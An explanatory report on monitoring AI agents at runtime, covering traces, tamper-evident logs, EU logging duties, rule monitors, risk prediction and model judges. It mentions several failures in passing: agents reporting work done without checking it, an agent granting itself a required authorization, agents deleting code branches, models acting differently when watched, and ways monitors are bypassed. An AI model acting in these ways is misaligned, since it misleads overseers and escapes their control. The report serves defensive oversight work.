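# Runtime monitoring of autonomous AI agents and the conditions for extending their authority

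## What are runtime monitoring and authority in an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools that can change things outside itself. For example, a clinic's agent might renew a prescription, and a bank's might close a fraud alert, correct an address or move money. Runtime monitoring means checking what an agent does while it operates, as opposed to testing it before release. An agent's authority consists of the actions its operator permits, the resources it may act on and the limits it must stay within. Monitoring matters for authority because an operator who sees little of what an agent does has little basis for letting it do more.

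The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes delegation, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own process and choice of tools. The vagueness causes practical problems. In a user study by Shome and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go. For monitoring, it is enough to ask whether the system takes several steps and whether those steps have effects. For example, an agent can change a patient's record by entering the wrong dose, whereas a chatbot that gets the dose wrong has only produced a wrong sentence.

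### One run, step by step

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or send a payment. The harness does that: it is the software around the model that gives it tools, enforces permissions and keeps records. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle fits other work. Take an invented case at a bank:

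1. An employee instructs the agent to review a fraud alert on a customer's card and resolve it. The harness combines this instruction with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of permissions. The resulting text is the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, in this case a request for the card's recent transactions.
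3. The harness makes the call, if the permissions allow it.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may now request the customer's travel notices and, after that, a call that closes the alert and unblocks the card.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message in place of a tool request, for instance a note that the purchases match the customer's trip.

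A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, so the five steps above are a very short run.

A monitor can read the text at every step, but some steps are more informative than others. Instructions and tool results can contain prompt injections, which are commands that an attacker plants in the hope that the model will follow them. A fraudster could put one in a payment reference, for example. The model's output often includes some reasoning, which helps a reader, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that this reasoning may not faithfully explain the action. The tool request is the most useful thing to watch because it contains the exact action and its details before anything has happened, so a check then can still prevent harm. Once the harness has made the call, a monitor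 can only limit or repair the damage. The closing message is weak evidence by itself because it is the model's own account of the run, so a monitor has to compare it with the calls the harness actually made.

People can intervene at the same points. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The harness can pause for a person's consent before a consequential action, show a person the results afterwards, or let the agent run until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, triggers human involvement. Operators can also attach their own checks to particular events, such as every attempt to write a file. The harness can also enforce a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling or a timeout without human attention. IMDA adds that the harness should deny an action by default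 if the approver is unreachable.

These controls apply only within the harness. Codex describes a sandbox to its model, a restricted space for running commands, but Bolin explains that this sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A buyer who hears that an agent is "sandboxed" should therefore ask which of its tools the sandbox covers.

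A trace is the ordered record of a run, including its inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and approvals. Observability is how well such records let someone work out what the agent did, why, and with whose permission.

### Authority and autonomy

Autonomy is how much of its permitted work an agent does without a person deciding at the time. People often confuse it with authority, but an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an agent that reads every account record in a bank overnight and flags oddities, with nobody watching, has high autonomy but little authority, because it cannot change the records. Another agent might draft wire transfers that go out when an employee clicks "approve". It has a great deal of authority because its work moves money, but little autonomy because an employee has to approve each transfer.

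IMDA makes the same separation, calling the two parts "action-space" and "autonomy". In its examples, one software agent may search and read any file without asking but can't write to any, while another may browse the web and modify files but needs consent at each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. Its example is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

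In the bank example, even reading can do harm, and IMDA counts access to sensitive data among the factors that make a failure worse. If the overnight reader can also send messages outside the bank, its authority is no longer small. The wire-transfer agent has low autonomy only while the employee reads what the screen shows. Similarly, Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn revenue after a simple user approval in practice poses risks close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

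Authority also includes limits, and an operator can set tight limits while leaving the agent highly autonomous. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps that month's total bank transfer. Nobody has to approve each salary, but secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that falls outside it.

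### Forms of human review

In shadow mode, an agent works on real cases, but its outputs have no effect. Staff do the job as before, and the operator compares their decisions with the agent's. This is the safest way to collect evidence from live cases, but it is less accurate for multi-step work. If the agent's first step would have changed a record, its second step starts from the unchanged record, so the later steps don't fully show what the agent would do in real use.

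Under prior approval, a person must accept each action before it takes effect. In retrospective review, the agent acts first and a person checks all or a sample of its actions afterwards. Sampling makes it practical to review large volumes, but it is poor at finding rare errors. For example, a random sample of a hundred actions will usually miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand.

An operator can use several of these forms at once for different kinds of action. Dayos, an automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The employee who raised the ticket confirms the outcome, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks.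 For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes.

Review after the fact suits reversible actions, but the sorting of actions into tiers is less convincing in places. An employee who asked for access to a system will confirm receiving it whether or not the agent should have granted it, and withdrawing the access later does not undo what the employee has seen. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate for any of the tiers.

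### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry already use. Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role while the agent works.

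| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request and takes no action without consent | Plans and directs the whole task |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and carries out parts of the task alongside the user | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the task and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the run, requests changes |
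| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off | Approves, rejects, supplies what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log or switches everything off |

The paper applies all five levels to one agent, using the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At L3, the agent might ask what the report should look like. At L4, it picks a format and asks for confirmation, and at L5 it delivers the finished report without consulting the user. The paper uses this example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

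An agent's autonomy seems to be separable from its capability in one direction only. A developer can always add approvals to a capable agent, but whether anyone can safely remove them depends on how capable the agent is. The evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose seems to reflect this. A tester starts the agent with no help and adds human involvement, round by round, until it passes a set success rate. The amount of help at that point determines the agent's autonomy level. This level measures capability, because it is based on the least help the agent needs. A hospital or bank may well choose to run the agent at a lower level.

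The scale also leaves out authority. An L5 agent that sorts newsletters is less worrying than an L4 agent that sends wire transfers, so an operator can learn little from an agent's level without also knowing what the agent can access.

The best survey of where products fall on this scale is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agents as they stood a year ago, on 31 December 2025. Chat-based assistants tended to be at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operated at L4 to L5. On business platforms, employees design agents at L1 or L2, but the finished agents often run at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with no person involved. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but its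 automatically triggered agents can run in the background without approval.

Tools for monitoring and stopping these products lagged behind their autonomy. Ten of the 30 gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, and another six gave only summaries of its reasoning. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four acted autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once.

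Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the products, so a missing entry may mean that a company has not disclosed a control rather than that it lacks one. They included only agents capable of at least L2, which skews the sample towards more autonomous agents. They also excluded agents built for a single field, such as prescription agents or banks' fraud agents, so the Index is evidence about general-purpose products, not clinical or financial ones.

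### Why testing before release is not enough

Tests that developers run on agents before release are useful but not sufficient. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why. Most tests take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

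Agents are also difficult to test because the system being tested can change. Bolin notes that outside servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a run. An operator or supplier may also replace the underlying model. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that account for such changes. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, but only for a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding one tool that can alter a database would void the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

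Longer runs are also more likely to contain an error. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps has probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup> of containing no error. At 99.9% per step, a run of 300 steps has about a 74% chance of being error-free. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance. Real steps are not independent, so the true probability can be higher or lower. An agent that sees a failed call in its results may correct itself, but an early mistake can also cause later ones. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Testing steps one at a time would not show either effect.

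IMDA advises releasing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, since nobody can anticipate every outcome beforehand. The operator must therefore decide repeatedly whether to drop an approval requirement, raise a payment limit or add a tool. Promotion means raising an agent's authority or autonomy based on evidence, and demotion means lowering it. Utah has let an agent renew prescriptions in stages, and a scheme for financial agents has tiers from T0 to T4. Stages or tiers are of little use without a rule for promotion that specifies what a clinic or bank must have seen an agent do, over how many cases and under what conditions, before giving it more authority or autonomy.

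## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

A clinic that wants its agent to renew more prescriptions on its own has to show what the agent did in earlier cases, using traces that someone who was not there can follow. A list of which tools ran and when will help an engineer find a crash, but it isn't enough to determine whether a renewal was right or whether anyone had permitted it.

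A usable trace records the instruction, who or what sent it, and when. It also records the exact model version, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product name. The trace must include the configuration in force at the time, which consists of the standing instructions, the list of tools and the permission rules. If the operator keeps these in a separate file and overwrites it, nobody can later tell which rules the harness was enforcing. The trace should also hold a copy of the data that the agent retrieved, as the agent read it. If it only links to a patient's medication list, for example, the list will have changed by the time anyone investigates.

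For each tool call, the trace should contain the arguments, the result, the permission that allowed the call and any approval. It should end with the cost of the run and the final outcome. The outcome should come from the system the agent acted on, for example as a pharmacy's confirmation, not from the agent's closing message.

A log needs separate entries for requests and completed actions. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a study of coding-agent records, found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded. A recorder that logged each edit when it was requested would have listed all 40 as done, and a reader could not have detected the error from the log alone.

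### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and includes a name, start and end times, and labelled values called attributes. It also carries a trace identifier shared by the whole run, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans come from several machines.

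OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for spans and attributes so that different vendors' tools can read the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, the coding agent Claude Code already sets many of the standard attributes itself, including the conversation identifier, the model and the tool name.

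The conventions are not finished, however. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. The repository lists their status as "Development", and it had no official release by 21 August. Greptime's (2026) release history suggests how much can still change. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider and reorganized the chat history, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to outside tools), and version 1.40 added a span for retrieving data. If a bank's alerts search for an old attribute name, they will find nothing after an upgrade, and staff may assume that nothing is wrong. Until the names are stable, it is safer to stay on one version and store its number with every trace.

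### A payment without an authorizer

Suppose a manufacturer's agent pays supplier invoices. One of its runs produces the trace below, whose spans all share one trace identifier. The table leaves out the model calls between the tool calls.

| Span | Parent | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run of the payment agent | None | Instruction: "Pay approved invoices due this week." Sender: service account AP-BATCH. Model version and start time |
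| 2. Read invoice | 1 | Invoice 5512: £48,200 due to a castings supplier, status "approved" |
| 3. Look up supplier | 1 | Account ending 0921; date of last change: six days earlier |
| 4. Send payment | 1 | Arguments: £48,200 to the account ending 0921. Result: payment accepted |
| 5. Final model call | 1 | "Invoice 5512 paid." Cost of the run: £0.09 |

A month later, the supplier complains that the money never arrived. An investigator can see every action and follow the payment to the account ending 0921, but can't find out who authorized it. AP-BATCH is a program's login that several employees and an automatic scheduler use, and the "approved" status doesn't include a name. The successful payment call proves that the agent was able to send £48,200, but it doesn't prove that anyone had given it permission.

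Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, list both problems among the threats to an agent's harness. They use "repudiation" for a failure after which nobody can determine which call or decision caused it, and "confused deputy" for an agent that uses a legitimate capability on behalf of the wrong person or for the wrong purpose. Their harness separates the action that the model proposes from the action that the host application authorizes. It is a design with published code, and they offer no formal guarantee of safety, but the separation is useful for record-keeping because it leaves a place between the two for the decision. For the manufacturer, the missing fields might look like this:

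| Missing field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Accounts clerk, staff number 2207 | On whose instruction did the run begin? |
| Credential | Issued by the finance director; existing suppliers only; £50,000 per payment; expires 30 June | What could the agent do, and who decided that? |
| Policy decision | Policy version 3.2, rule 14: payments above £25,000 need approval | Why did the harness pause or allow the call? |
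| Approval | Finance manager, staff number 0418, 09:41; personal limit £100,000 | Who accepted this payment, and did that person have the authority? |
| Approval screen | Supplier's name and amount, without the account number | What did the approver know? |
| Fingerprint of the approved call | Identical to that of the call in span 4 | Did the harness send exactly what the manager approved? |
| Bank's settlement record | Settled at 14:10 | Did the money move? |

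The investigator can now see that the finance manager had the authority to approve the payment and that the harness sent it unaltered. If the fingerprints had differed, the fault would have been in the harness. The approval screen omitted the account number, so the manager could not have noticed the change. The company should fix the screen and check how the supplier's details changed.

An organizational chart is not proof of oversight, according to a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies sometimes treat it as proof, but under the guide they should name the reviewer, specify that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route, and record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An operator can attach most of this information to the payment span as custom attributes.

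### Uptime and correct work

All five spans in the example finished without an error, so a dashboard of response times and failure rates would have shown no problem. Rao and colleagues call this kind of measurement operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is running consistently. They separate it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still does what its operator intended. A bank's operational figures can be excellent while its agent pays the wrong people.

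The *Soei* study measured a gap of this kind in real use. It covers 45 sessions that one developer, the first author, ran with the agent in the VS Code editor between April and October 2026. The sessions contain 20,577 tool calls, of which only 0.9% failed. Khan and Kumar K S divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 of them. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent ran no independent check after its last code edit. Running the changed program, building it, testing it or opening the page in a browser all counted as checks.

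A set of written rules did the sorting. For each of three versions of the rules, the first author took a random sample of 30 episodes that the rules had labelled unverified and inspected what the agent had done after its last edit. This changed the result considerably. The first version labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified, partly because it missed informal checks, such as loading a changed module to see whether it worked. The final version labelled 25.1%. In the last audit, 25 of the 30 episodes labelled unverified really had no check, and one of 30 labelled verified had none either. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

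0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234,

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. About one code-changing episode in four, then, ended with the agent handing back work that it had not checked since its last edit. The agent's own claims of completion fared worse. Of 322 items that it ticked off its to-do list after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the tick.

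These figures come from one developer using one product, and the developer was also the auditor, so other teams' rates could be very different. The rules miss tests that a person ran by hand outside the session, which makes the agent's work look less checked than it was. But they record only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so the share of episodes without a successful check may be higher than reported. The study did not measure how many of the unverified edits were wrong. It is better evidence that ordinary work is sometimes called done without being checked than of how often this happens.

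The same test would be easy to apply elsewhere. A prescription agent could reread the record after a renewal to confirm the drug and dose, and the operator could count the runs in which it did not do so. This would show only that the agent had written what it intended. Judging whether the patient should have had the drug would require a clinician or later results.

### Reasons and causes

A trace may also contain the model's written reasoning, for example that it paid the invoice because the account matched the supplier's file. That may not be the real reason it paid. Rao and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which monitoring such reasoning showed early promise but needed more research. They also cite a warning from Balesni and colleagues that a model might appear cooperative while being watched and pursue other aims when it expects not to be caught.

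An operator can test a stated reason by running the case again with one thing changed. In the payment example, a tester would give the agent the same invoice with an account that does not match the file, using simulated tools so that no money moves. If the agent pays anyway, the payment did not depend on the match. Because outputs vary, the tester has to repeat the comparison many times. The test also requires the original input, the retrieved data, the configuration and a model version that the supplier still offers, which is another reason to record all four. Even then, the result is evidence of how the agent tends to behave rather than proof of what caused a particular payment.

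### Keeping the record intact

A trace is weak evidence if the people or programs under investigation can edit it. The harness should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no tool that can change it. A hash chain adds further protection. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Each entry *e<sub>i</sub>* in the log gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

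*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e<sub>i</sub>*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If someone changes "rejected" to "approved" in one entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any after it. Khan and Kumar K S built such a log from their 45 sessions. When they altered one entry in the middle, the check detected it. The log held 42,398 events in 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the raw records, and a laptop checked the whole chain in 0.34 seconds. At this scale, storage and checking time are not good reasons to keep an editable log instead.

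An insider who controls the entire log can change an entry without breaking the chain by recalculating every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the operator can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an auditor or another party outside its control. The chain also can't reveal an event that the harness never logged. For payments, the operator can find missing entries by comparing the log with the bank's statement.

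### Work that passes between agents

Reconstruction becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. The payment agent might ask a second agent to verify suppliers, and that agent might call a third at an outside company. If each passes on the trace identifier, an investigator can connect their records. The identifier doesn't establish who the agents are or whom they act for, so each handover must also include the identities of both agents, the person at the start of the chain, and the permissions passed down it. Otherwise an agent with broad permissions can carry out a request from someone who has none. Standards for this are immature. Rao and colleagues point to a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol by which one program authorizes another, with credentials for agents.

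Timing is a poor substitute for these records. In the *Soei* corpus, 24 pairs of sessions were linked by a file that one session wrote and the other later read. A rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of these pairs, because the typical gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. The study identified files by location rather than contents, so a few of its links may be false, but the typical gap is so long that removing them would not make the ten-minute rule reliable.

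### Privacy and retention

The more complete a trace is, the more damage it can do if it leaks. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records across 16 of the 45 sessions. People had typed only 44 of them. The rest were in the agent's messages and tool arguments, because the agent repeated secrets it had come across. In a clinic, an agent would repeat diagnoses throughout its log in the same way.

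Their prototype avoids the problem by storing no content, only the type of each event, its status and scrambled references to files. A search of it for credentials found none. Such a log could prove that a prescription agent had written to a record at 10:15, but not which dose it had entered. A hospital needs the dose, so it might keep the fingerprints in a tamper-evident log and the contents in a separate store with tighter access and its own deletion date. It could then delete a patient's data without breaking the chain. Records without names can still be harmful, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify the user, as Rao and colleagues note, citing Chan and colleagues.

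A tool that kept only one day of history would have lost the beginning of 19 of the 45 coding sessions, because they lasted more than 24 hours. A supplier's complaint about a missing payment can take weeks to arrive. The retention period should therefore depend first on how long errors take to surface, and only then on storage costs.

### Obstacles that practitioners report

Rao and colleagues collected their list of difficulties from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Some affect every kind of monitoring. Participants lacked trusted standards and tools, and methods that suited one use often didn't carry over to another. Outputs varied, models and products changed quickly, and human review was hard to scale. Companies had little incentive to share incidents, competition discouraged oversight, and monitoring needed money and specialists that many organizations did not have.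 Other difficulties belong to one of the six kinds of monitoring into which the authors divide the field:

| Kind of monitoring | Reported difficulties |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Comparing models; setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift, a change over time in inputs, behaviour or error rate; finding reliable correct answers; tracking results over long periods |
| Operational | Joining logs from scattered systems; counting costs beyond computing |
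| Human factors | Understanding who the users are, what they intend and how they and the system affect each other; making use of usage data; collecting feedback without burdening people |
| Security | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Tracking breaches of terms of service; following complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Defining measures of benefit; recording harm that is spread thinly over many people; following the use of models that anyone can download |

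The list covers AI systems generally, not just agents, and does not rank the difficulties by how common or serious they are. Two of them matter a great deal for traces. Records of a single payment may be spread across the harness, the accounting software and the bank, and the model provider may hold details that the manufacturer never receives. Correct answers also tend to come late. In the invented case, nobody could label the payment as wrong until the supplier complained, and a renewal that harms a patient may take even longer to discover.

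### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Moving money does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*.

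According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use the systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must monitor the systems and, if they have reason to think one presents a risk, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory documents and meet the general monitoring duty by following those rules.

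None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

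Article 12 also leaves a lot of discretion over what to log. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, it does not explicitly require the log to name an approver. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The manufacturer's original trace had most of these entries but did not show who had authorized £48,200.

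## How does a monitor detect trouble, and what can it do in time?

A monitoring program that reads each trace entry as the harness writes it can warn someone or stop the agent mid-run. It might check the entries against written rules, pass them to a second model for judgement, calculate the chance that the run will end badly, or test whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Each method misses problems that another would catch. The methods also differ in how early they can detect trouble, which matters most when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

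### Rules about sequences of events

A rule monitor compares the trace with conditions that people wrote in advance, which computer scientists call runtime verification. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends it for language models because their inner workings are too opaque for anyone to prove the models safe before release.

Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice example wants a recent approval for every payment above £25,000. In words, whenever the agent requests such a payment, someone must have approved that same payment within the past hour. In symbols:

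□ ( pay(*p*) ∧ amount(*p*) > 25,000 → ◆<sub>≤1h</sub> approve(*p*) )

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if so, then", and ◆<sub>≤1h</sub> means "at some point in the past hour". The letter *p* stands for a single payment, so an approval for one invoice does not cover another. Everything the rule requires must already have happened when the model requests the payment, so the monitor can decide immediately.

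Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested rules of this kind on simulated agents for casualty evacuation and military supply. Their monitor tries each requested call on a copy of the system's state and lets the real call run only if the copy breaks no rule. A check took about five microseconds on average. A simpler monitor that judged each call separately missed six of nine attacks and refused three of nine harmless runs. The full monitor, which remembered earlier calls and also checked locations and content, stopped all nine attacks and refused no harmless runs on its strictest setting. The researchers designed the attacks and the rules themselves, so this is weak evidence about attacks they did not think of.

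They also found two ways around their own rules. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without passing through the check, and the agent could issue itself the authorization that a rule required. They fixed these problems by covering every tool with the same effect and by counting only authorizations from someone other than the agent. A bank could easily make the first mistake if it put a rule on the "send payment" tool but still let the agent change a supplier's account number just before a scheduled payment.

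Broad rules catch more problems but also interrupt more legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

Other conditions are too vague for code to check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the firm met the deadline in microseconds, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If a developer leaves that decision to code as well, the check will pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

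### Predicting an unsafe state

A rule usually detects a violation only when the agent is about to commit it. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn earlier by learning from past runs how often each situation leads to trouble.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination is a state, and the expert marks the dangerous ones as unsafe.
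2. ProbGuard converts each recorded run into a sequence of these states.
3. It counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. In the paper's example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 moves, or 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. To avoid treating a move as impossible just because it never occurred in the sample, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible.
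4. It calculates the chance of staying safe from each state *s*:

*S*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) × *S*(*s*′)

The sum is over every possible next state *s*′. *S* is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a run that has finished safely.

Suppose a payment agent has drafted a payment to a recently changed account. In past runs, it next checked the account 60% of the time, paid without checking 30% of the time, and reread the invoice, which leaves it in the same state, 10% of the time. If a check always leads to a safe ending, the probability of a safe ending is *S* = 0.6 + 0.1*S*, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would intervene before anything has gone wrong. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

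Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it in two simulated settings. In household tasks, the agent used the model GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A monitor that stops most runs will prevent most accidents even if it picks the runs at random, so the 2.60% figure is less impressive than it looks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes this comparison for a different monitor, which cut wrong answers by 23 percentage points. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut them by about 19. Similarly, stopping household runs at random until only 10.42% of tasks finished would have left about 7% of runs unsafe. Warning the agent worked much better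 than chance, as it cut unsafe runs by 65% but completed tasks by only 20%.

The other setting was a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard warned before every violation, in one case by 38.66 seconds, but it also raised false alarms in every safe scenario. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios. At 0.3, it raised none, but average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. A check took about 0.1 seconds in this setting, so the shortest warning was useless.

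In household tasks, calculating the risk afresh took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Storing the answers in advance cut this to between 5 and 50 milliseconds, depending on the number of states. A bigger weakness is that each model came from only 30 runs. By the paper's own analysis, guaranteeing a stated accuracy requires at least 185 runs in driving and 530 in household tasks, and sometimes far more. The chain also cannot use information that its states leave out. If no condition records that a supplier's account changed last week, for example, the prediction cannot reflect that change. The paper reports no clinical or financial test.

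### A second model as judge

A language model can assess things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether an action fits what the user meant. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change or command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier can now review each tool call before it runs. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that this had become standard on several plans. In past incidents at Anthropic, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, and another tried to alter a production database.

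gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first of the classifier's two stages missed 6.6% but raised false alarms on 8.5% of calls, so the second stage reduced interruptions but increased misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, in which the classifier missed 81% of unauthorized actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of permitted ones. Operators should therefore test such a classifier on cases like those their own agents will face, including ambiguous ones.

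Judges can also have trouble following a long interaction. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks with human review of generated conversations with a deployed food-ordering agent. The automatic gate caught two of nine recurring faults in one batch, and none of 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations. The judge was better at catching faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults that required connecting several messages, as when a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after putting dairy in the cart.

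The gate performed poorly partly because the judge's findings did not reach it. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of them were filed under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. Connecting the notes directly to the gate would not have been a simple fix, because it would have stopped 57% of conversations. Operators should test a gate by planting known faults and counting how many stop a run, rather than how many the judge flags.

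A small statistical model can sometimes detect failures better than a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared the two at finding runs in which an agent reported success but had failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the statistical model found 72% of these false successes and the best judge found 13%. The statistical model took about a millisecond and the judge about four seconds.

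A judge also adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent and a judge that agree because both used the same outdated source. It also points out that a different model helps only if it makes different errors. When checking a payment, for example, a judge would be more useful if it read the supplier's original contract instead of the account file the agent had just used.

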